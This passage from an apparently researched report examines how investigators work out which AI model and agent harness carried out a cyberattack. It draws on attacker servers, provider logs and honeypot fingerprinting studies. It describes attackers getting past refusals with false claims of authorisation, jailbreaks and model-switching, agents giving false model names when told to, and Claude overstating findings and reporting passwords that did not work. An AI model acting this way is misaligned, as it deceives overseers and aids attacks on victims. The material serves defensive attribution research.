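The refusals are at odds with what Talos and CrowdStrike saw, where merely claiming to have permission was often enough. Acronis points out that several commercial models asked this operator for proof of authorisation, and that nobody knows how they would have reacted to a forged letter. BOSSAI therefore shows only that commercial safeguards held against this person. It also shows why investigators should read failed requests as well as successful ones. Without the failed requests, the local models would look like the operator's first choice rather than a fallback.

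### Open machines that name no model

An attacker's server may not reveal which model was used. The security company TrendAI examined three exposed servers used in attacks on organisations in Japan, but The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that the models remain unknown. On one server the harness was CyberStrikeAI, the platform that Microsoft had linked to the attack on an internet provider. It divided the work among 44 agents and produced reports in the same format on at least 19 organisations. The researchers could describe how this attack was organised in more detail than most victims could, but they could not identify the model.

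It is difficult to tell from recovered files whether AI wrote them, even when there are thousands. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) describes another Talos investigation, of a server that held 6,360 files and records of scanning aimed at more than 650,000 systems. Talos found strong signs of AI authorship in 209 files, about 3%. The rest showed mixed or inconclusive signs, or might have had some help from AI. AI may have written some of those too, since a tidy script may contain no clue to whether a person or a model wrote it.

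Talos used language models to sort through the 15 gigabytes of data. The models were good at summarising scripts and matching them to their logs, but judgements about AI authorship needed far more checking by people. These judgements concern only whether a model wrote a file, which is easier to determine than which model wrote it.

Investigators can also learn which service an attacker used to reach a model without learning which model it was. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes an open directory, found by the security company SOCRadar, that contained 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. A person approved each step, and the harness, OpenCode, carried out the intrusions using commercial models from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one account. The article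 doesn't name the models. OpenRouter may be able to identify the model that handled each request, so asking it first would be more useful than asking every developer in turn.

### Attacks that use several models

Most of these attackers had access to more than one model. In late October 2026, CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, had used the ARTEX harness against more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) names only one model, DeepSeek, in its headline, but CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) refers to DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM". CrowdStrike had recovered agent transcripts from a control server that the group intermittently exposed. A victim's logs would probably not have revealed the second model.

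Cost is one reason attackers combine models. CrowdStrike's researchers saw older models in almost all cases. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) quotes the company's view that the main barrier to larger AI campaigns is how much model use an attacker can afford, rather than engineering complexity. That gives attackers a reason to use a cheap model for routine steps, or to steal someone else's access. One of the attackers that TrendAI studied was looking for AI services to take over.

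Refusals are another reason. CrowdStrike found groups exploiting differences between models' safeguards, including between models from the same company. In one of Talos's cases, a Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find weaknesses in apps that run inside Telegram. The model refused, and the attacker argued with it at length before switching to an uncensored one, which did the work. The agent later copied one app's database of more than 1,300 users. Talos names neither model. If the transcript with the refusals had been the only one to survive, it would have looked as though the safeguards had prevented the attack.

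An operation may also use different models for different tasks. The Spanish- and English-speaking group in CrowdStrike's report used one agent to direct the attack and another to carry it out. In BOSSAI, commercial models helped to build a system whose attacks ran on altered open-weight models. Recording BOSSAI only as an open-weight attack would be misleading, because proprietary services may have contributed to the infrastructure. Calling it an attack by commercial models would be more misleading, because those models refused to do the hacking itself.

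The question of which model was behind an attack may therefore have no single answer. With good session logs, an investigator can identify which model performed each task, how the attacker accessed it, and whether the task succeeded. Unit 42's attacker used DeepSeek, through DeepSeek's own API, for the autonomous attacks that failed, and may have used Codex, through a proxy, for the attack programs. No model has been linked to the thefts.

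### What careful attackers leave out

Every exposed machine in these reports was found because an attacker made a mistake, so careless attackers are over-represented in the evidence and in any count based on it. A skilled group that keeps its servers closed and deletes its logs may use different models, or get access to the same ones in other ways.

The problem exists within a single machine too. The attacker Unit 42 studied took some precautions, such as emptying folders after use, limiting Codex's stored responses and sending the Western tools' traffic through a proxy. As a result, investigators have good records of DeepSeek's part in the campaign but can mostly only guess at Codex's. An investigator who only counted log entries would conclude that Codex hardly mattered, but the attacker had tried to keep its entries off the disk.

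AI agents may make such mistakes more common, even among people who would not make them themselves. An agent that can run any command can also open a folder to the internet, as Hermes Agent did, and its operator may not be checking its work. BOSSAI's operator had told the agents not to bother him. But attackers can learn from published reports, and confining an agent to a separate folder would take little effort.

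An attacker could also plant evidence. Changing a model name in a settings file or adding a foreign-language comment to a script is easy. Faking months of session logs that match events on victims' systems would be much harder. Investigators can check the times and commands in a transcript against the victims' records, and the model's host can look up the account linked to a recovered key. If neither check is possible, a settings file alone is weak evidence.

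Despite these faults, an attacker's machine can provide evidence that no company has. BOSSAI's local models had no outside host to record their prompts, and the victims' logs could at best have suggested automation. Acronis learned about the models only because it could see the machine they ran on.

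## Asking the companies that host models

A company that hosts a model may hold the prompts, replies and account details from an attack, even if the attacker left nothing exposed. These records can identify the model more reliably than anything a victim has. But the company first has to find the right account, which may belong to another victim. Outsiders usually see only what the company decides to publish.

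### From an account to an attack

A provider can start with a suspicious account and work towards the victims. It runs programs called classifiers that check requests for signs of abuse, and its staff investigate the accounts that look worst. Anthropic used automated checks and investigators to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It also found a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

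An account comes with contact details, payment details and the internet addresses its user connected from. Attackers can falsify all of these, but someone who runs hundreds of accounts will probably reuse something. Anthropic looks for such overlaps to trace a whole group of accounts to one organisation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) suggests that providers also look for network traces of the relay tools that attackers use to pool accounts.

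Investigators can connect an account to a particular intrusion by comparing the account's transcript with the victim's logs. Suppose a hospital's server recorded the upload of a file called qx7_41b.php at 02:14:07. If the provider has a model reply from 02:14:05 that contains an instruction for the harness to upload a file of that name to that server, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A match on a common command would be much weaker evidence. Google can make this comparison itself, because it has both Gemini's logs and evidence from the break-ins that its own staff investigate.

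Because the harness returns results to the model, the provider can often read what the victim's server sent back. The server's responses are better evidence of what happened than the model's summary, which may be wrong.

Sometimes another company has also observed the attack. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that took over suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. Microsoft had described the same method in July. Its account supports Anthropic's on how the attack worked, but only Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do.

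### The extortion campaign of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways, helped the attacker move through networks, and disguised a hacking tool to get it past Windows Defender. It then analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

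The attacker had also written a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. It began with a cover story that the user was testing networks under official support contracts, then listed attack methods and priorities. Cisco Talos later found similar files on attackers' exposed machines. Anthropic did not need access to the attacker's machine to see the instructions, because the file supplied context for every exchange with Claude.

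Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic labelled its exhibits "simulated" and replaced names, sums and commands with descriptions in brackets. It named no victims and published no internet addresses that other organisations could look for, although it shared technical indicators with partners. It also didn't explain how it arrived at 17 or how many of those organisations had confirmed a theft. The claim that the attacker used Claude therefore depends on Anthropic's own account, but Anthropic was in a very good position to know. The number of victims is less certain, since "potentially" could cover organisations that the attacker targeted without success.

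### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a larger operation, GTG-1002, which the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and divided the attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

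The most disputed claim was that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which reached several per second. In the Mittwald case, speed could not distinguish a model from a script. Here Anthropic already knew that a model was involved, because the requests had come to Claude, and their speed is enough to show that nobody was typing each one. Anthropic also noted that Claude had taken in far more data than it wrote, and treated this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen files by itself. This is weaker evidence, because a person who asks for a short summary of a long document produces the same imbalance.

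None of this gives a percentage unless Anthropic also explains what it counted. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Measured by time, the person's share could be under 1% or as much as about 14%. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had to build the harness, which was the hardest part. He estimated that the attack would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

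Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. An investigator who counted every success Claude reported in the transcripts would have counted too many, so it matters that Anthropic checked the intrusions separately.

Many security specialists objected to the report's lack of detail. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that the report had no indicators of compromise, the evidence other defenders can use to look for the same attack. The researcher Kevin Beaumont told his followers that the report contained nothing they could act on and that existing tools already detected the techniques. A consultant quoted by The Stack described it as "90% Flex 10% Value", and another expert, Daniel Card, called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jen Easterly,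 a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code and failures. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs it had agreements with.

These are good reasons to doubt how autonomous the attack was, and they show that the report was of little use to defenders. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that the attackers used Claude.

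The evidence for China is harder to judge. Klein said the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, and that their targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours and holidays can at most suggest a country, and anyone can imitate them. The overlaps could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published them. MITRE, which runs the ATT&CK catalogue, describes the group more cautiously as "likely China nexus".

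Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that they wanted attention. Their choice looks less odd now that CrowdStrike and Anthropic have reported several espionage groups using Claude, so the hackers may simply have wanted a good model.

Anthropic has become more open since then. Its September 2026 report lists domains, internet addresses and malware names for some of its cases, and WDBO noted that it also includes snippets of code and prompts. A company can look for those addresses in its own logs. One X user quoted by The National (2026) still complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified", and outsiders cannot check the account records or full transcripts.

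### Accounts that belong to someone else

Stolen keys can keep an attack going for weeks. A French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September report ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist built a scanner to find keys that developers had left in public software packages, then switched between the keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' own. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

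Investigators can try to separate the attacker's requests from the owner's by checking when an account's language, working hours or subject matter changed, and by asking the owner which requests were theirs. This is harder if the attacker switches between keys, because each account then holds only a small part of the attack.

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that used stolen customer keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service and resold the access. Microsoft's account data led to the customers whose keys had been stolen, and it took a lawsuit to identify people in the network. Microsoft sued in December 2024, obtained a court order to seize a website that the network relied on, and in February 2025 named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The network was selling the means to make abusive images rather than to break into computers, but a provider tracing a cyberattack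 through stolen keys would face the same problem.

A reseller may also make it unclear which model was used. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. If an attacker bought this service, their settings would list Claude as the model, but Anthropic would have no record of the attack.

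Anthropic also reports the reverse, involving much larger companies. It accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and passing off the answers as those of its own Kimi model. It says DeepSeek did something similar to selected customers who used outside harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode. Both companies allegedly wanted Claude's answers as training data. Anthropic competes with both, and nobody outside can check its logs. If Anthropic is right, an attacker could have connected directly to DeepSeek and received Claude's replies. DeepSeek would then have the records needed to identify the attacker, while Anthropic would see only a fraudulent account set up to forward requests.

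This casts some doubt on cases that looked settled, because an official API address in a settings file is no longer enough to prove which model answered. In one such case, the attacker Unit 42 described connected to DeepSeek's own API in May 2026 through an outside harness, Hermes Agent. Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek cover two weeks in July, and Anthropic does not mention Hermes Agent, so there is no evidence that Claude took part in that attack.

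### Models left open to anyone

Some attackers don't use an account at all. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a tool that the security company Symantec caught using a decoy system, or honeypot, that posed as an unprotected AI service. The tool's operators sent the decoy their entire working prompt, with instructions to scan for targets, break into websites, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The prompt also came with about 74 tools and a jailbreak that presented the theft of secrets as ordinary development work.

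The operators evidently expected a real model to plan the attack, but they had not chosen which one. The tool uses whatever it finds, including private model servers and gateways to a company's paid accounts, so the model could change from day to day without the attacker knowing its name. Any records would belong to the owner of the exposed system, who may not know that anyone else is using it.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measured how much interest such systems attract. The researchers studied Ollama, the program that PromptLock used, because it requires no password by default and people often leave it open to the internet. A search engine for connected devices listed nearly 20,000 exposed copies. The researchers built a decoy called Ollure, which responds like Ollama but has no model behind it. One version gave fixed answers, while the other kept track of each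 visitor's session and could repeat a word on request and do simple sums. They ran one copy of each version in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and another on a university network for 84 days, until 20 September 2026.

The decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. In about 79% of them, visitors only asked what models or software the server had. Another 56,063 were requests for a model to process something. Most of those were trivial, such as multiplying seven by eight, and were probably tests of whether a real model was present. Only 19 prompts were requests for plainly harmful material, such as a recipe for methamphetamine. A few visitors tried to run mining software, read files or download models without trained refusals.

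The study is good evidence that people are looking for open models, but little evidence of how often they use them in attacks. Some of the visitors were legitimate scanners that survey the internet for research, while attackers who wanted to use a model may have noticed the decoy and left. Visitors sent more than 1,500 requests to reverse a random string of letters, which a decoy that could only repeat words and do sums would have got wrong.

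Ollama can also pass requests on to models in the cloud, and more than 9,000 of the requests to the decoys were for cloud models. An investigator who finds an Ollama address in malware may still need to ask a cloud host for its records.

### Hosts with little to show

Even an honest and cooperative host may have no transcript by the time someone asks for it. If a company deletes prompts after 30 days and the victim discovers the intrusion after four months, the transcript will normally be gone. Hosts such as DigitalOcean and Hugging Face may never have had one. A payment record might survive and show that a customer used the service on the night of the attack, but not what the customer asked the model to do. Victims should ask likely hosts to preserve their records as soon as they suspect a model was involved, since the law may not require a host to keep them.

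Attackers can also spread their work over several hosts. Google observed UNC5673, a group linked to China, using a relay tool to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Companies can reconstruct this kind of activity if they share what they have. Anthropic did this with a network of fake dating apps whose operators used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and short replies. But someone has to notice part of the activity first, and a host that keeps no prompts has nothing to share.

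### When a company rules out its own model

In May 2026, Google announced that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The exploit was a script for bypassing two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google's researchers saw signs of AI in the script's textbook style, its many explanatory notes and a severity score the model had apparently made up. They did not name the model, but wrote that they did "not believe Gemini was used".

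The words "high confidence" in the same sentence refer only to the use of AI. Google gave no level of confidence for its statement about Gemini and did not explain how it had checked. Google's claim about the use of AI may have been weaker at first, because SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that the attacker "likely leveraged" a model, and the word "likely" does not appear on Google's page.

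Fortune (2026) reported that Google thought the model was most likely neither Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Google can search its own logs for Gemini, but it can't search Anthropic's logs for Mythos. It may have asked Anthropic, or judged Mythos unlikely because very few people had access to it. Either could be a good basis, but readers can't tell which it was.

If Google is right, the attacker could still have used any other model on the market, so a denial adds little. Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators initially see a 70% chance that the attacker used one of three large providers (including 20% for Google), a 10% chance of a smaller host, and a 20% chance of an open-weight model on private hardware, and that a provider's search would find genuine use 90% of the time. If Google searches and finds nothing, the probability that the attacker used an open-weight model on private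 hardware rises only from 20% to 24%.

If all three large providers find nothing, their combined 70% shrinks to 7%, and the probability of private hardware becomes 0.20 / (0.07 + 0.10 + 0.20), or 54%. That is a substantial change but hardly proof, and it depends on how good the searches are. If the searches would find genuine use only half the time, the probability of private hardware is 31%, and the attacker still more likely than not used one of the three providers.

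A provider's search of its records can miss an attacker's requests for many reasons. The provider may have deleted the prompts or agreed with a business customer not to keep them. The attacker may have rewritten the code afterwards, or asked for it in small pieces that match nothing in the finished script. The model may have run on another company's cloud service, where its developer cannot see the requests. Or the provider may have searched only the accounts that its classifiers had flagged. A company that denies involvement should explain what it searched for, in which products and over what period.

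In its September report, Anthropic similarly said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging, since those models have the strictest safeguards. But Anthropic relies on those same safeguards and its monitoring to find misuse, so the report would not include an attacker who got past both.

Even a perfect search by every large provider would not cover smaller hosts, exposed servers or unreleased models like the one that broke into Hugging Face. The attacker might also have used no model at all. To conclude that an attacker ran an open-weight model privately, investigators need positive evidence, such as the altered models that Acronis found on the BOSSAI operator's machines.

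### What companies choose to publish

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that providers share findings only when it suits them. Publishing can bring commercial benefits. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that AI developers need enormous investment and attract attention partly by announcing how dangerous their models might be. A provider that reports its model ran most of an espionage campaign admits that its safeguards failed, but also advertises what the model can do.

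Disclosure can also harm a company, as OpenAI found when California sued it over the Hugging Face break-in. In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, and the company had to switch them off temporarily for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski link the order to the models' ability to find software flaws, which Anthropic itself had publicised.

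Companies have more to gain from some claims than from others. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a criminal who used Claude to extort hospitals, so its account deserves considerable trust. The claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign is more flattering and needs more outside support. So do claims that a company's safeguards drove attackers away, or that its competitors have been secretly using its model.

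Google had an obvious interest in ruling out Gemini, but it does disclose some misuse of the model. The same report describes a hacking group that got Gemini to help look for flaws in routers by asking it to play a security expert. Outsiders would probably never have learned of those prompts if Google had kept quiet. The report also describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to operate a victim's phone, but that disclosure is weaker evidence of openness because the security company ESET had already made the connection public.

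Companies also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It describes about half a dozen cyber operations in detail but has banned hundreds of accounts for cyber misuse. Anthropic also publishes more about such cases than many hosts do, so Claude is more prominent in the public record than it would be if every host reported what it found.

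## Identifying a model by its behaviour in a decoy system

An investigator who has neither the attacker's machine nor a host's records can still try to recognise the model from what it writes and does, which researchers call model fingerprinting. Models from different developers use different wording, make different mistakes and approach tasks differently, and some of these patterns persist across sessions. Recognising them is fairly easy when the investigator can question the model, but much harder after an attack, when only the effects of the model's actions are visible.

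### Questioning the model

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) covers the easy case, a chatbot that answers anyone's questions. The paper's tool sends the chatbot eight questions and uses the replies to identify which of 42 model versions is behind it. The tool was right 95% of the time with eight questions and 90% with three.

Asking a model its name was unreliable. Most of the models could not identify themselves, and only one gave its exact version. Others gave the wrong name. SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4. According to the researchers, this usually happens because the developer trained the model on another model's output. A company can also instruct its chatbot to give a false name. But a wrong answer still helps identify a model that gives it consistently, and "Who created you?" was the best question of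 this kind. Requests for something harmful also helped, because models word their refusals differently. So did sentences that mix several languages, because models differ in which language they reply in.

The version that scored 95% chooses from a fixed list of models. A more flexible version turns the answers into a list of numbers, called a signature, and looks for the closest signature in a database. To add a new model, an investigator only has to store its signature. This version was right 91% of the time for models the researchers used to train it and 81% for models they added afterwards. A separate check for models with no stored signature was right about 82% of the time.

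LLMmap was least accurate on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with other people's fine-tuned versions of it. An attacker who strips the refusals out of an open-weight model also creates a slightly different version, which may look like the original.

### Watching an agent work

An agent's actions can identify its model too. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that made them decide, for example, whether to test a change, how to recover from a temporary failure, and what to do when the specification contradicts the tests. They picked the right model out of 24 in 91 to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. When they included models for which they had no reference sessions, the score was about 80%, with known and unknown models weighted equally. *AgentTrace* (2026) identifies a model from how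 it uses tools, and tests this on open-weight models instructed to claim to be GPT-4o.

Both methods suit a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, because the customer gives the agent its instructions, which the victim of an attack can't do.

A website owner's position is more like the victim's. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script recorded their clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and pauses. They measured how well the models could be identified from these recordings using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.75. It took about 100 recorded events to get close to that, and after ten the average was 0.27. The abstract's figure of up to 96% is for the most recognisable model on its best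 task.

These fingerprints also depended heavily on the harness. When the researchers trained their classifier on one harness and tested it on another, it did about as well as guessing. Training it on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A classifier trained on Wikipedia sessions also did badly on Amazon sessions. An investigator would therefore need sample sessions with the attacker's harness on a similar task, and may not know which harness the attacker used. Changing the software that ran the model mattered much less, although the researchers tested this with only three models.

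Trace, which Ediga and Chattopadhyay published in May 2026, comes closer to a real attack. It identifies the model behind a hacking agent from the commands the agent runs on a decoy. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trace named the right model family in 98% of sessions. A single command is usually too conventional to identify a model, but a whole session apparently contains much more information.

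However, the test was easy. Trace chose among seven models, each from a different family, so the test didn't show whether it could tell related models apart. All the agents attacked in the same scenario, and the test sessions were the same kind as the training sessions. In a real attack, the investigator wouldn't have a list of possible models or know what the attacker had asked the model to do.

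### Decoys that ask for a name

*Say Shibboleth*, published in November 2026, covers many more conditions. Its title refers to a biblical story in which soldiers recognised their enemies by how they pronounced the word "shibboleth". The researchers cannot question the attacking model or see its replies, but they control the system it is attacking, so they can build a decoy that releases what the agent is trying to obtain only after the agent supplies something that helps identify the model.

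One decoy poses as an MCP server that holds keys and passwords for electricity substations. To open a session, an agent has to state which model it is using. The request looks plausible because the real protocol has an optional field about access to a model. The agent then has to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a plan for undoing the change before it receives the keys. A second decoy imitates a company's change desk and communicates through A2A, a protocol that agents use to message each other. It asks the agent to name its model and harness, then to write a longer set of documents. A third decoy is a server that agents reach through SSH, a standard method of remote login. It asks for the names of the model and harness but not for any prose.

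Agents gave their true model name at some point in 89% of runs, but they often gave false names too, including many names of retired models. On the MCP decoy, 13 of the 15 models in the study claimed at least once to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 claimed to be GPT-4o. One agent running Grok 4.6 first claimed to be GPT-4o, gave its real name after several refusals, and within half a second claimed to be GPT-4o again and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the end it had used 41 names, not counting differences in spelling.

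Pasquini and colleagues deal with this by accepting the first valid name. A valid name has the right format, belongs to a language model, and is not on a list of placeholders and names that models often wrongly give as their own. For the Grok agent, the rule skips GPT-4o and correctly picks Grok 4.6. Across all the runs, the rule was right 89% of the time, compared with 76% for taking the first name the agent gave. Among the runs in which the agent gave its true name at some point, the rule failed in only one.

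Ignoring retired names makes sense for proprietary models, which outsiders can't use once the developer withdraws them. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models in this way once people have downloaded them. The list of borrowed names includes Mistral Large 2407, whose weights Mistral published in 2024. If an attacker's agent were still running on a copy of that model and named it, the rule would discard a correct answer.

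Earlier decoys relied on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the model will read. The researchers compared this with their own approach, using five models. Their decoy, which required the model's name in a login form, got the true name in 14 of 15 runs, while a published injection got it in none of 30. The agents recognised the injection, and in 12 of 21 runs they then called the machine a honeypot or a trap. That count excludes 20 runs in which the agent had looked up the decoy's name on the lab's network, because the name contained the word "trap". No agent treated the required name as hostile during the attack, because a login field is an ordinary obstacle and a message addressed to an AI model is a strange thing to find on a server.

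### Recognising a model by its writing

When an agent gives no valid name, the researchers compare its writing with samples from known models. They split each text into overlapping sequences of two to five characters within words, so that "rollback" yields "ro", "rol", "roll" and so on. They count the sequences, give more weight to those that appear in few texts, and average the results over everything the agent wrote to get its fingerprint, *f*.

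For each known model *m*, they store a template, *T*ₘ, which is the average fingerprint from several simulated attacks. They also calculate μ, the average of all the stored fingerprints. The method then picks the model with the highest value of

cos(*f* − μ, *T*ₘ − μ).

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. Subtracting μ removes what all the texts share, such as the vocabulary of change requests, and leaves the differences between models. More elaborate methods did no better on the models they had been trained on and did worse on new ones.

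Most of the effort went into designing the decoys. The researchers define how informative a request is by how much different attackers' answers to it overlap. A request scores 0 if all attackers would answer it in the same way and 1 if their answers would never coincide. Nobody can calculate this score directly, so they had Claude Opus 5 design decoys, ran simulated attacks on them, and used another agent to judge how easily it could tell the attackers apart. Afterwards, they asked the attacking agents whether they had suspected anything, and used the answers to improve the next version.

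The main evaluation used 15 models. Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, and the others ran in three general-purpose harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Each agent received one of seven tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities, stealing passwords or getting in unnoticed. The researchers ran six simulated attacks for each combination of model and harness. They tested the writing comparison on attacks they had not used to make the templates.

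| Decoy | Model, from declared names | Model, from writing alone | Model, from both | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% | Not measured |
| A2A change desk | 90% | 54% | 92% | 85%, from declared names |
| SSH server | 84% | No prose collected | No prose collected | 81%, from declared names |
| Update controller | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 92%, from behaviour |

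An investigator who relied on writing alone would be wrong about half the time, but guessing among 15 models would be right only about 7% of the time, so the models clearly write differently. Writing is better for drawing up a shortlist, since the right model was among the top three in 67% of runs on the MCP server and 78% on the change desk. Some models are easier to recognise than others. Writing alone was enough to identify Grok 4.6 in 81% of its runs and GLM-5.3 in only 21%.

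The researchers also tested the writing comparison on tasks and harnesses left out of the templates. With a new task, accuracy fell to 36% on the MCP server but stayed at 54% on the change desk. With a new harness, it was 41% and 51%, respectively. This is a much smaller loss than Lugoloobi and colleagues saw with browsing agents, probably because a harness strongly influences clicks and pauses but passes on text more or less as the model wrote it.

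Combining names and writing scored 90 to 92% in all of these tests. Most of that score came from the names, because the combined method uses writing only when there is no valid name. On the MCP server, adding writing improved the result by three percentage points. The figure of about 90% therefore applies to attackers who have not told their agents to hide what they are.

### Recognising the harness

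The fourth decoy is designed to reveal the harness's own fixed behaviour. It poses as a system for updating a group of computers, and its log appears to leak a password and two access tokens. Some harnesses, though not OpenCode or Claude Code, hide anything that looks like a secret before the model reads it. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw both cut the middle out of certain tokens, but they mark the gap with different characters. If an agent tries to log in with a shortened token, those characters show which harness shortened it.

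Other tests can separate those two. The decoy keeps one request waiting for 150 seconds. Some harnesses cut off the command, while others leave it running and let the model do something else. The decoy also gives the agent several computers to check. If the model asks for all the checks at once, one harness may run them together and another may run them one at a time, which changes when the requests arrive.

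The researchers wrote their rules from the harnesses' source code before running the tests. The rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. In 44% of runs, a clear-cut sign identified the harness, and these signs were never wrong. In another 47%, the identification was correct but relied on weaker signs that the model could have produced by itself, such as by setting its own time limit.

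This experiment used only six models, and Claude Opus 5 was the only one that ran in Claude Code, so some of the success with Claude Code could be due to the model's habits. Hermes Agent, OpenCode and Claude Code have all turned up on real attackers' machines, but the evaluation did not include ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI, the hacking harnesses that Microsoft linked to real intrusions. Attackers can also modify a harness. Renaming it, as one operator did with ARTEX, would not affect these tests, but changing its time limit might.

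### Attackers who give a false name

An attacker who knows about such decoys can tell the agent to lie about which model it is. Pasquini and colleagues tried this with six models on the A2A change desk, and the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. Accuracy from declared names fell from 95% to 8%, and the combined method did just as badly because it accepts any valid name. Identification from the agents' writing alone was still right in 77% of these runs, compared with 81% when the same models had no instruction to lie.

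As a fix, the researchers propose accepting a declared name only if they have a writing template for that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This raised the combined method's accuracy on agents that gave a false name from 8% to 79%.

The stricter rule worked so well partly because all the false names in the test belonged to models without templates. It would not catch a false name that belonged to one of the 15 models with templates, and it also discards the true names of new models. In a small trial on the open internet, one decoy recorded an attack by DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which the researchers had tested. The writing comparison can only identify models with templates, so this identification must have come from the agent's declaration. Under the stricter rule, the researchers would have ignored that declaration and attributed the attack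 to whichever of the 15 models wrote most similarly.

The figures from this test are not comparable with those from the main evaluation. On the same decoy, writing alone scored 54% with 15 models and 77% with six that lied, but lying does not make a model easier to recognise. The smaller test used a single task, and each model ran in only one harness. The templates came from the full set of earlier attacks, so they covered every model, harness and task in the test. The choice of models probably explains little of the gap, because in the main evaluation writing alone identified these six in an average of 53% of runs, compared with 49% for all 15.

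The small difference between 81% and 77% suggests that an instruction to lie barely disguises a model's writing. With a lying attacker and a longer list of suspects, the 45 to 54% from the main evaluation is a better guide to accuracy than 79%. Accuracy may be even lower if the attacker also tells the agent to change its style, which this test did not include.

### Models without a template

All the percentages for writing are based on the assumption that the attacker used one of the models on file. The method cannot return "none of these", so it always picks the nearest template, however poor the match.

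Suppose that 1,000 attackers visit the change desk, none gives a usable name, and all write enough for a comparison. Suppose also that 300 of them use models without templates. The method correctly names the models of 54% of the other 700, or 378 attackers. It gets the remaining 322 wrong, along with all 300 whose models have no template. Only about 38% of the attacks receive the right name, and the method's answers don't show which ones.

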